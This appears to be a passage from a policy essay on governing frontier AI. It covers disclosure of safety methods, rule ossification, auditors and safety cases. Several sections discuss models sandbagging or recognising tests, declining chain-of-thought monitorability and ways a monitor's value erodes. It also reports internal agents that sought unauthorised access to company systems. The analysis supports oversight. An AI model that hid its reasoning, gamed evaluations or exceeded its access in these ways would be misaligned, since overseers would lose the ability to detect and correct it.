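Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, takes a harsher view in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It argues that each of the three developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" within two years, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI does not say which changes it means. The charge of walking back fits Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause. It fits Google DeepMind and OpenAI less neatly, because they gave themselves permission to lower their protections under certain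 conditions, which does not show that they have done so. ARI also mentions companies that "allegedly reinterpreted" their own requirements, which would fit the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* criticizes self-regulation because developers can revise their commitments "at will". The group proposes that a regulator set minimum standards and never let the level of protection fall below the one already in force, though it could relax the technical requirements if safety research justified it. The paper also separates whether a company followed its framework from whether the framework was good enough, two questions that an outcome statement tends to merge. A company that lowers its threshold can still say it followed its framework.

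The companies' reasons for revising thresholds deserve some weight. Thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and a company that could never correct them would be stuck with its mistakes. The argument that a competitor's release has made a safeguard pointless is also coherent, but any company can make it at any time, and outsiders can't easily check it. Timing is a better test of good faith, because a company that revises a threshold long before any model approaches it has less to gain than one that revises it when a finished model is waiting for release.

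### What a method description would have added

In each of these cases, a description of the method could have included the missing fact, but a company could also have written a long, accurate description that left it out.

| What the developer can truthfully report | What a good description would add | How a selective description could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 99.9 per cent. | The harness kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the score without this was 62.7 per cent. | Explain the adapted harness at length and never mention the other score. |
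| The model searched the web for 92 per cent of election questions. | Which products have search switched on, and how many answers were correct. | List the questions and the searches but not the errors. |
| The model never exceeded its authorised target. | Whether safeguards were on, and how often the model recognised the trap. | Count only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. |
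| The model is below our threshold. | The previous threshold, the date of the change and the reason for it. | Record the change as a clarification among dozens of minor edits. |

Descriptions help most with the setup, because the developer always knows which settings it used and can state them briefly. An outsider with access to the model can then repeat the test. Descriptions help less with recognition, because a developer can't describe what it hasn't measured, and a law that required only a description of the test would not require that measurement.

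Selective detail is hard to punish because every sentence may be true, and it can even make a document look more thorough. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz thought it had chosen its charts of performance against cost to favour its own models, although readers could find what they left out in the announcement. The first chart included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, where it is very expensive. That cost may well be correct, but few customers would need to pay it.

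Choosing the best of several runs is another form of selection. The 99.9 per cent was the highest of Astra's six scores in the adapted harness, but the choice hardly matters there because the lowest was 96.7. In the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, so a developer could describe a single run accurately and still make the result look much better or worse by choosing which run to report. A disclosure rule can address this by asking for every run of a test that the developer made, with the settings for each.

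### The EU Code's partial remedies

The EU Code of Practice comes closest to such a rule. When signatories test for serious risks, they must try to draw out the model's full abilities (elicitation). They should use tools and settings at least as good as those available to the attackers they are worried about, and match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model. A company that sells a model with retained reasoning could therefore not rely on a test that deletes that reasoning. The Code also calls for methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately performing below its ability (sandbagging).

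These requirements apply to the full assessment a company must carry out before putting a model on the market. Between full assessments, the company runs "lighter-touch" tests at points it chooses and justifies itself, and these do not have to meet the same standard. A weak test setup could therefore miss a growing danger for a while, particularly in a model the company uses only internally.

The five samples from each test in the Model Report must be random, so a company can't pick the ones that look best, but five samples can miss a problem. If suspicion of a test appears in 13 per cent of a model's transcripts, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is 1 − 0.87^5, or about 50 per cent. If a dangerous answer appears in 1 per cent of outputs, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and an official would need about 300 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The AI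 Office can ask for more samples, so the five are best treated as a way to decide which tests deserve a closer look.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. Outside evaluators choose different questions, as SecureBio did when it found a refusal rate 17 points below OpenAI's own. They can also try several setups if the company gives them access to both the version customers will use and the one with the fewest safeguards. The company could not then dismiss a bad result as a product of the wrong interface. But a model may recognise an outsider's test as easily as its developer's.

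The Code lets developers set their own thresholds but makes it harder to change them unnoticed. A signatory's framework must define levels of risk, justify them and explain which mitigations each level requires. Whenever the signatory updates the framework, it must record how and why in a changelog with a version number and date, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. At least once a year, it must also assess whether the framework is still adequate, and list and explain any times it failed to follow the framework.

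The company must also estimate in its framework when a model will exceed the highest risk level that its models have reached so far, which could expose a convenient change to the levels. If it forecasts that a model will cross the next level in March and then raises that level in February, the AI Office will have both documents and can ask for an explanation, though the public may see only summaries or nothing.

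## Ossification: rules and methods that fail to keep up with AI

Ossification occurs when a rule or method stays in use after better ones exist, because changing it is slow or costly. It can happen in two ways. First, a rule may be hard to amend, as the American rules for small aircraft were until Congress forced a rewrite. Developers can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like, but a legislature that puts a safety method into law may need years to remove it. Second, a firm may be free to change its method but keep the old one because a regulator or auditor expects to see it, much as a factory buys the pollution-control device that the regulator used to set the emissions limit. Making rules easier to amend would not help with this second problem.

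### How slow is rulemaking?

US federal agencies normally make binding rules by publishing a draft, inviting comments and then issuing a final version. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra procedures, compulsory analyses and outside reviews had burdened this process. In a later account for the Center for Progressive Reform, he blamed presidents and Congress for demanding more analysis, and the courts for starting to take a "hard look" at the technical basis of each rule, which led agencies to take great pains to prepare for lawsuits.

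McGarity also worried that if a new rule takes years of staff time, agencies have a reason to leave old rules alone or to steer firms by less formal means, in which the public has less say. Those means can ossify too. The FAA took 36 years to replace its guidance on system failures, even though the guidance was not a binding rule.

Jason and Susan Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, tested the theory with data. For *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010), they used records from every federal agency actively writing rules between 1983 and 2006. The agencies issued a sizeable number of rules relatively quickly. Procedural constraints even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), they studied 1950 to 1990 and found fairly weak evidence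 that ossification was serious or widespread.

Earlier research had also cast doubt on the theory. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found hardly any link between how long a rule took and whether the White House budget office had reviewed it. The article adds that case studies can mislead, because a delay that seems to come from the budget office may really come from a dispute inside the agency.

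Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in the Yackees' 2012 study undermined the theory of ossification. He objected, among other things, that they needed a standard for when rulemaking takes too long. In a summary of his reply, he suggested relying on people who know what each agency is trying to achieve, and wrote that a "veritable army" of them consider ossification a serious problem.

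Both kinds of evidence have gaps. A count of the rules that agencies issued can't include rules they never attempted, and a few important rules may have taken much longer than the average. Experts may remember the worst delays best. The Yackees' data are still the better evidence on the usual speed of rulemaking, but a rule issued at that speed can arrive too late for AI, as the recent history of one safety method shows.

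### A 2025 law on monitoring written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this text and flag a plan to cheat or cause damage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in this method. The paper, by about 40 researchers, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave two reasons why monitoring can work. First, the transformer, the usual design for these models, limits how much reasoning a model can do before it produces each piece of text. So on a long problem, the model has to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division. Second, models tend to write out some reasoning even when they could do it without writing.

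The group warned that the method was fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift from readable English, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it less honest. New designs could let models reason internally without writing anything down. The group therefore asked developers to measure monitorability (how well monitors can catch a model misbehaving) and publish the results. It also cautioned against firm commitments to protect written reasoning in its current form, since these might hinder better safety measures.

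Suppose a legislature had ignored that caution and, in late 2025, required every large developer to run a monitor that reads its models' reasoning. This was plausible, because Delaney, Guest and Araujo were already considering that year, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, what governments could do to preserve the method. The law would still have looked sensible in March 2026, when OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

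By September the evidence had changed. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its card for GPT-6 Astra, as The Stack noted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and had substantially more control over its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. Google DeepMind called its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning was still legible.

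This decline can happen without anyone breaking a rule. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models could do more without written reasoning when the underlying model was better at predicting text, the basic aim of the first stage of training. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The OpenAI team considers both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. A developer that fully obeys the 2025 law could therefore still erode its benefit just by building better models.

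In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before release, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report that draws on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The institute still finds monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

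### What the law would secure and what it would miss

The imagined law would have done some good. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how AI agents inside OpenAI spent several days in 2026 working to gain unauthorised access to the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. A legal duty to run the monitor would have addressed that failure directly, if it covered internal use.

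But a duty to run a monitor cannot ensure that the reasoning it reads is useful. Suppose that in a test with 100 harmful actions, a monitor that sees only the agent's actions catches 60, and one that also reads its reasoning catches 90. The developer then trains a model whose reasoning reveals less. The first monitor still catches 60, but the second catches only 68, so reading the reasoning adds 8 detections instead of 30. The developer still complies with the law, and an inspector who checks only that the monitor is running will see no change.

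A stricter law could even have blocked a method for making models' reasoning easier to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) advised developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". A legislator might have turned this reasonable advice into a ban on rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues have since improved monitorability with rewards that such a ban would have prohibited. Their method rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. As Bakker and Anwar explain in their summary, it does not use a monitor as the judge, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. Monitorability improved in all three of the test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, though the researchers do not yet know how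 well the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion.

The table compares the imagined law with two alternatives, for a model whose written reasoning reveals less than before.

| What the 2025 law requires | What it would still secure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run a monitor that reads the written reasoning | A working monitor on every model covered | Reasoning that the model no longer writes down |
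| Catch a stated share of harmful actions in a test | A measured level of detection, by any method | Harm unlike the test, and models that recognise the test |
| Describe how you monitor models and how well it works | A record of the decline | A developer that reports the decline and releases the model anyway |

The last row resembles what happened with Astra. OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew a good deal of criticism and still released the model. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The disclosure did not depend on a law about written reasoning. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU Code turns researchers' 2025 request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office.

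### Does describing a method freeze it?

A duty to describe methods leaves developers free to change them, but the wording of the request could still discourage change. Suppose a state's form says, "Describe how you monitor your models' written reasoning." A developer that has switched to reading signals inside the model would have to leave this blank or explain why it no longer applies, while a rival that still monitors written reasoning could answer easily, even if its monitor had stopped working. If the form instead asked how the developer detects harmful behaviour by its models, neither would have an advantage.

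Davies and Bearman tried to avoid this problem when they proposed five things for developers to report about monitorability, such as how readable the reasoning is and how often harmful behaviour evades the monitor. They sent an earlier version to about ten researchers for comment, and the most substantive advice was to specify what developers should report and let them choose the test. The proposal still depends on written reasoning, so it would become outdated if developers found a better source of evidence. But one of the five items, "uplift", would give warning of this. It measures how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. If the difference shrinks, Davies and Bearman recommend reconsidering how much effort to spend on preserving the method. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommended that developers publish test results only until the tests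 demonstrably lack safety value.

Audits could make it harder for developers to drop old methods. An auditor can easily confirm that last year's monitor is still running, but needs more expertise to judge whether a new one is as good. The developer may find it safest to keep the old monitor and run the new one beside it, which takes money and staff time from other safety work. This is only a prediction for AI, because the mandatory audits in Illinois do not start until 2028.

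California's requirement to justify material changes within 30 days should cause less delay, because a developer, unlike a British offshore operator, does not need approval first. Bad publicity is probably a larger deterrent to change, since a company that drops a named safeguard seems to be weakening its commitment to safety even if the safeguard no longer works. The requirement also gives developers another reason to be vague, because a developer that promised only to "monitor its models" can drop a particular method without changing its framework and so has nothing to justify.

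So far, there is little sign that describing methods keeps developers from changing them. Anthropic described its biology filter in the same post where it announced a replacement. The leading developers have also revised their frameworks often enough that critics complain the frameworks change too easily. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the revisions discussed earlier before California's law took effect, so those revisions are weak evidence of how developers behave under a legal duty.

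A public record of abandoned methods would be useful. Because OpenAI published both its March study and its September card, anyone can see that a reassuring finding about models' control of their reasoning held up poorly within six months. A legislator deciding whether to keep a monitoring requirement would need that information. The justifications California requires could provide similar information about other methods, as long as developers explain which test result or incident led to the change. A statement that the company had "updated its safeguards to reflect current practice" would not help another developer considering the same method.

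Developers could also give earlier warning by publishing trends. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls for all leading developers to publish how their models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as the models get better at predicting text. OpenAI has already done so. With data from several companies, outsiders could estimate how long monitoring written reasoning is likely to remain useful.

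### Updating devices already in law

A data centre that performs 10^19 useful operations a second would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. One ten times as fast would take less than 12 days. The threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

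A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. First, as computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it, including some whose models are far behind the leaders. The law's revenue test for large developers limits this problem. Second, better training methods may let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A developer could then release an equally dangerous model without being covered by the law, however large its revenue.

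California requires its Department of Technology to review each year the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, and to recommend changes. The department cannot make the changes itself, so the threshold stays the same until the legislature votes to change it. The review does not cover safety methods, so the department would not have to consider whether a common one had stopped working. New York and Illinois would each have to amend their own laws.

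New York's new office can at least add reporting requirements itself, but it could face the kind of delays McGarity described, because the factors said to slow federal agencies also exist in the states (Yackee and Yackee, 2025, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*).

The European Union gave its regulator more power to adapt. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable.

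The EU Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework and model evaluations. Nobody has to amend this phrase when a better method appears. A company that relied on reading its models' reasoning in 2025 may have to do more now that the reasoning reveals less. The drawback is that a company and the AI Office may disagree about which methods qualify.

California also refers to standards that can change, by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. But consensus can lag behind the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's advice on written reasoning was only eight months old when OpenAI reported Astra's decline.

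A standard tied to the best available practice can also become less demanding. If every leading model becomes harder to monitor, the best monitor may catch less than an ordinary one did in 2025, yet a company using it could still claim to be state of the art. Requiring developers to state conditions for failure in their Model Reports partly addresses this. A developer that relies on monitoring a model's written reasoning could set a minimum detection rate, and would have to update its report if a later test fell below that rate, even if no competitor had a better monitor.

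## Secrecy, checking and revision: proposals for combining goals with described methods

Even if a developer names a goal, describes its method and states what result would prove it wrong, the public gains little unless someone competent reads the document. Drafters of an AI disclosure law therefore have to decide who may see a method description, who can judge it, and how much the law should specify. These choices affect one another. A developer will disclose more to a regulator that keeps filings secret, but a secret filing protects the public only if the regulator employs people who understand it.

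### Who sees the method

Developers can object that rivals would copy a published method, attackers would get round it and thieves would use it to steal the model. Each objection applies to different details. Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology from its training data. A full description would list the topics removed, explain how the developer recognised them, and give the amount of text removed and the effect on test scores. The list of topics could guide someone who wants to build a weapon. The amounts could show a rival how the company assembles its training data, which is a valuable secret. The test scores might embarrass the company, but they wouldn't help the rival or the weapon builder much.

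Secrecy gives a filter limited protection once the product is on sale, because attackers can experiment with the filter without having a description of it. If a filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded ones has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of getting at least one through. The developer can lower the odds by closing suspicious accounts, and secrecy helps with this because an attacker who knew what triggers a ban could stop just short of it.

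Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent will learn how their system works, so they rely on a secret key that the owner can change. An AI filter has no such key, so if its weak points leak, the developer has to retrain it. This is a reason to keep the exact rules and training examples confidential, even though disclosing an outline is harmless.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for defences against theft. An intruder can't practise on a company's internal network as freely as on a public chatbot, and a failed attempt may raise an alarm. A published description of the defences would considerably reduce the intruder's risk.

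Disclosing a safeguard to rivals benefits the public, because a safeguard that works for one developer may work for others. But a company has less reason to pay for research if competitors copy the results. It usually loses less by disclosing a safeguard than by disclosing a method that makes a model more capable, because few customers choose a model for its biology filter. The loss can still be significant when the safeguard also improves the product, as with the filter Anthropic introduced in August, which blocks fewer legitimate researchers.

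Confidential filing also prevents outside researchers from comparing methods, a problem that takes longer to notice. This is one reason the evidence for safety cases is still poor.

| | Public filing | Redacted public version | Confidential filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check it | Anyone | Anyone, for the part that remains | The regulator and the people it appoints |
| What it suits | Test results, known failures, changes of method | An outline of how a mitigation works | Exact filter rules, lists of removed topics, defences against theft |
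| Main weakness | The developer writes less | The developer usually decides what to remove | Outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator read it |

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have combined confidentiality with government checking. It would have let the Attorney General obtain the unredacted report of a developer's annual audit, according to the summary on LegiPlex. It would also have exempted safety documents from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's records. Without such an exemption, a state that promises confidentiality may have to break its promise when a journalist or a rival files a request.

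Several states may soon hold confidential reports from the same few companies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states share these reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This is practical because New York's AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. Sharing would let a state with few specialists benefit from another state's analysis of the reports, but one break-in could expose every company's filings.

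The best arrangement would decide whether to publish each detail by the harm its release could do, instead of making a whole document public or secret. Test results and known failures can nearly always be published. Someone other than the developer should decide disputed redactions, because companies tend to claim too much confidentiality. In the English diesel litigation, manufacturers redacted their software settings, and a judge found no proper justification.

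### Who can judge it

California's Office of Emergency Services sets up channels for incident reports and risk assessments, according to AGORA's summary of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), but does not approve frameworks or releases. New York's office can add to what developers must report. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

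These powers are of little use without staff. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and a proper review of one report takes four specialists three weeks. The reviews would need 480 person-weeks a year, or about eleven people working full time. That is a small team, but the developers want to hire the same people. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published a report on California's law in November 2026. By then one of its writers had gone to the Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Three moves are too few to establish a trend, but they illustrate the competition. Britain's offshore regulator charges companies for its reviewers' time, which helps with funding but not with recruitment.

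Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They say governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other industries to cover new technology, much as programmers build up technical debt when they take shortcuts to ship software on time and have to fix them later. A federal agency could hire one strong team instead of leaving each state to build a weak one. The proposal currently lacks the support it would need in Washington, since the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains.

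The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (2026) makes the best case for working with what California has. Singer, Bateman and colleagues begin with the problem that a government that acts early may entrench policies that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They propose that companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and that government bodies verify it. Legislators can then learn something for the next law even from a disappointing disclosure. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53.

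SB 53 so far relies more on trust than on verification. Singer and colleagues accept that the state must strengthen its means of evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed a framework must be, which they see as a question for the people implementing the law.

#### Auditors and embedded evaluators

California's legislators have repeatedly tried to require independent audits of AI developers. SB 1047 included an annual audit. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added third-party audits to SB 53 over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), but the final law did not include them.

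The state has since begun to build an auditing profession. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). Its sponsors said it would create voluntary safety standards through a state commission, and that a companion bill, AB 1405, would set up a registry of independent auditors (*Bauer-Kahan, McNerney partner on AI safety bills*). An early version of AB 1405 also set minimum standards for audits (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). The full registry must be working by 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Developers in Illinois will need auditors a year earlier.

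Who chooses the auditor matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In 2013 Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment, and pollution is easier to measure than the effectiveness of an AI safeguard. It is still much better evidence than anything available on AI audits.

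AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state assign evaluators. They would be embedded in large developers, according to the summary on Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) page. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. They would also have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

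The bill would also extend the law to more developers. It would define a "large" developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so low revenue would no longer exempt a company from the main duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, notes that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as the European one.

An embedded evaluator might have seen several of the facts that outcome statements hide, such as how many requests a model refuses with its classifiers switched off. The evaluator would also see work in progress, before the developer had decided what to report. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, points out, though, that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits. Some are easy to predict:

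- An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, or hope for a job there. State assignment removes one of the pressures on Boeing's delegated engineers, who worked for the company they were checking, but it does not remove this one.
- An evaluator who moves from one developer to another takes knowledge of trade secrets along.
- The public may treat an evaluator's presence as proof of safety, even if the evaluator has no power to object to a weak framework.

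Critics may also say that such bills protect the leading companies by burdening their challengers. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports AB 1, replies that its serious restrictions apply only to frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That answers the criticism for small start-ups, but it is less convincing for a developer just over the threshold, because some compliance costs are fixed. Fixed costs of $5 million a year, for example, would equal 5 per cent of a $100 million research budget but 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion one.

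### How specific the rule should be, and how it changes

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed an order of events for regulation in *From Principles to Rules*, before any of the American state laws existed. They contrasted a high-level principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule naming the exact protocol for a test. They saw these as ends of a spectrum and asked how specific each requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. They applied these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, protection of model weights and monitoring for misuse, since a law could sensibly be stricter about some practices than others.

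They advised starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers complied, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Rules would become more specific over time. They listed seven assumptions behind this advice and said that anyone who rejected them might prefer more rules from the start.

| Assumption in 2024 | How it looks at the end of 2026 |
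|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true, as the decline in monitorability showed. |
| Many safety practices are new | Partly true. Several developers use classifiers, but nobody has a settled way to test a model that recognises tests. |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly true, though outside testers have found faults in them. |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true, as the incentive to make vague promises shows. |
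| Regulators lack expertise and information | Still true in California. The EU AI Office at least has the right to the information. |
| Regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can write a detailed rule | Plausible, but British offshore regulators accepted safety cases that contained unsupported claims. |
| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | True of the largest, which rewrite their own frameworks often. |

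The assumptions have held up fairly well, but the American states adopted only part of the advice. They gave developers the freedom that Schuett and colleagues recommended but set no binding principle that mitigations must satisfy. California added little oversight, and Illinois added some by third parties. The EU came closest to adopting the whole proposal, since its Code requires "appropriate" mitigations and a regulator can question them.

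#### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same centre, recommended that developers make a safety case for each model. Under its proposal, a safety case must be about an outcome, so a list of good practices does not qualify, nor does proof that the developer followed its own framework. The developer must also show why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, which means defending the thresholds it chose.

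Buhl and colleagues sketched an example in which a risk was unacceptable if the model had at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million years of use without such an event to show from experience that the risk was below this threshold. They instead used an "inability argument", that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. They included a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once improvements used up that margin, the developer would need a new safety case. They did not claim that the argument would be sound for a real model.

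A developer can no longer use the inability argument once its model is able to do serious harm. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause such harm, and Buhl and colleagues warned that nobody yet knew how to establish either claim reliably. OpenAI reached that point in cybersecurity when it began to treat its models as "High" risk.

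They thought safety cases were most useful where a developer could not sensibly commit to a specific safeguard in advance, because the models were poorly understood and the methods changed quickly. A safety case could then support a broader promise, such as keeping risk acceptable. But this required better methods for writing the arguments and reviewers able to challenge them. They advised governments only to "consider" safety cases for checking compliance. The EU's Model Report now includes much of the content of a safety case, but neither the EU nor any of the three states makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its case.

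#### The substitution clause

The EU Code shows how a rule can name methods and still allow others. For security, a signatory first sets a goal by stating which attackers it intends to keep out, such as criminal groups or disloyal employees. The Code then lists measures, each with an objective. A signatory that doesn't follow a listed measure must use another that achieves the same objective.

Suppose the listed measure is to encrypt a model's stored weights, and the objective is to stop an intruder from using a stolen copy. A company might instead split the weights among several machines so that no single theft yields a working model. It could do this without waiting for anyone to amend the Code. It would have to explain in the Model Report how its security measures meet its goal, and the AI Office could then ask what would happen if an intruder got into all the machines.

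A small company with no security specialists can follow the list. The clause also requires a company that wants to depart from the list to justify doing so. Its weakness is that judging whether another measure "achieves the same objective" takes expertise, and a company may find the listed measure safer to defend even when it knows of a better one.

By contrast, a company does not have to match the Code's examples of safety mitigations. Once a regulator has a safety mitigation worth making the default, it could require companies to match it, as the Code does for security. California's new standards commission might eventually list such mitigations, although its standards would be voluntary.

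#### How far to go

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The history of the imagined law on written reasoning supports this view. A transparency law also holds developers to their safety commitments without a legislature having to decide which commitments are best. Lawmakers in other states seem to find this attractive, since CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those built around published safety frameworks.

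Someone who accepts all this could still object to requiring detailed method descriptions. Writing them takes time from people who could be improving the safeguard, and longer documents may hide more. American courts are also wary of laws that compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on contested subjects. On this view, a law should require companies to disclose a few facts that the public can use, such as incidents and test results, and leave the rest to them. The argument is persuasive about opinions and padding but weaker on methods, because a reader cannot tell what a test result measured without some account of the method.

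The enforceable minimum standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would go much further. The best reason for them is that a developer who only has to disclose can report a weakness and release the model anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra. A minimum also helps careful companies, since rivals could no longer gain by doing less. But it is hard to base a minimum on a measure of danger good enough to deserve enforcement when one model's refusal rate can differ by 17 points between two tests.

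California may soon consider an even stronger bill, SB 27, which was introduced on the same day as AB 1. It would limit the share of computing power that developers use for AI research, and could limit how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would have thought it too risky a year earlier. Its limits concern the pace of development, so they would not determine what a developer must disclose about a mitigation.

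### A sample clause, tested

The following draft combines a goal with a description of the method, the results and the known limitations. It borrows the substitution clause from the EU Code and follows American emissions law in tying detail to a question the reader must answer.

1. Goal. A large developer must not release a frontier model, or use it extensively within the company, unless it can show that its mitigations keep each catastrophic risk below a stated level against attackers of a stated skill. The developer must express the level as a number or an observable condition. The regulator may set a minimum standard.
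2. Method. For each mitigation it relies on, the developer must describe what the mitigation does and how the developer built it, in enough detail for a qualified reader to design a test that the mitigation might fail.
3. Results. The developer must report every test of the mitigation that it ran on the released version or on any version it considered releasing. It must give the settings, the number of attempts and the number of failures, including results with other mitigations switched off. Where it has no such result, it must say so.
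4. Limitations. The developer must list known failures, important conditions it has not tested, and a result that would lead it to withdraw the model. The regulator may not penalise a developer merely for reporting a failure or limitation.
5. Changes. The developer may replace a mitigation at any time with one that meets the goal at least as well. Within ten days it must file the new description and results and explain why it dropped the old method.
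6. Readers. The regulator and its assigned evaluators receive the full filing and may repeat any test. The public version may leave out only trade secrets and details that would materially help someone defeat a mitigation. It must include the numbers of attempts and failures, and the regulator decides disputed redactions.

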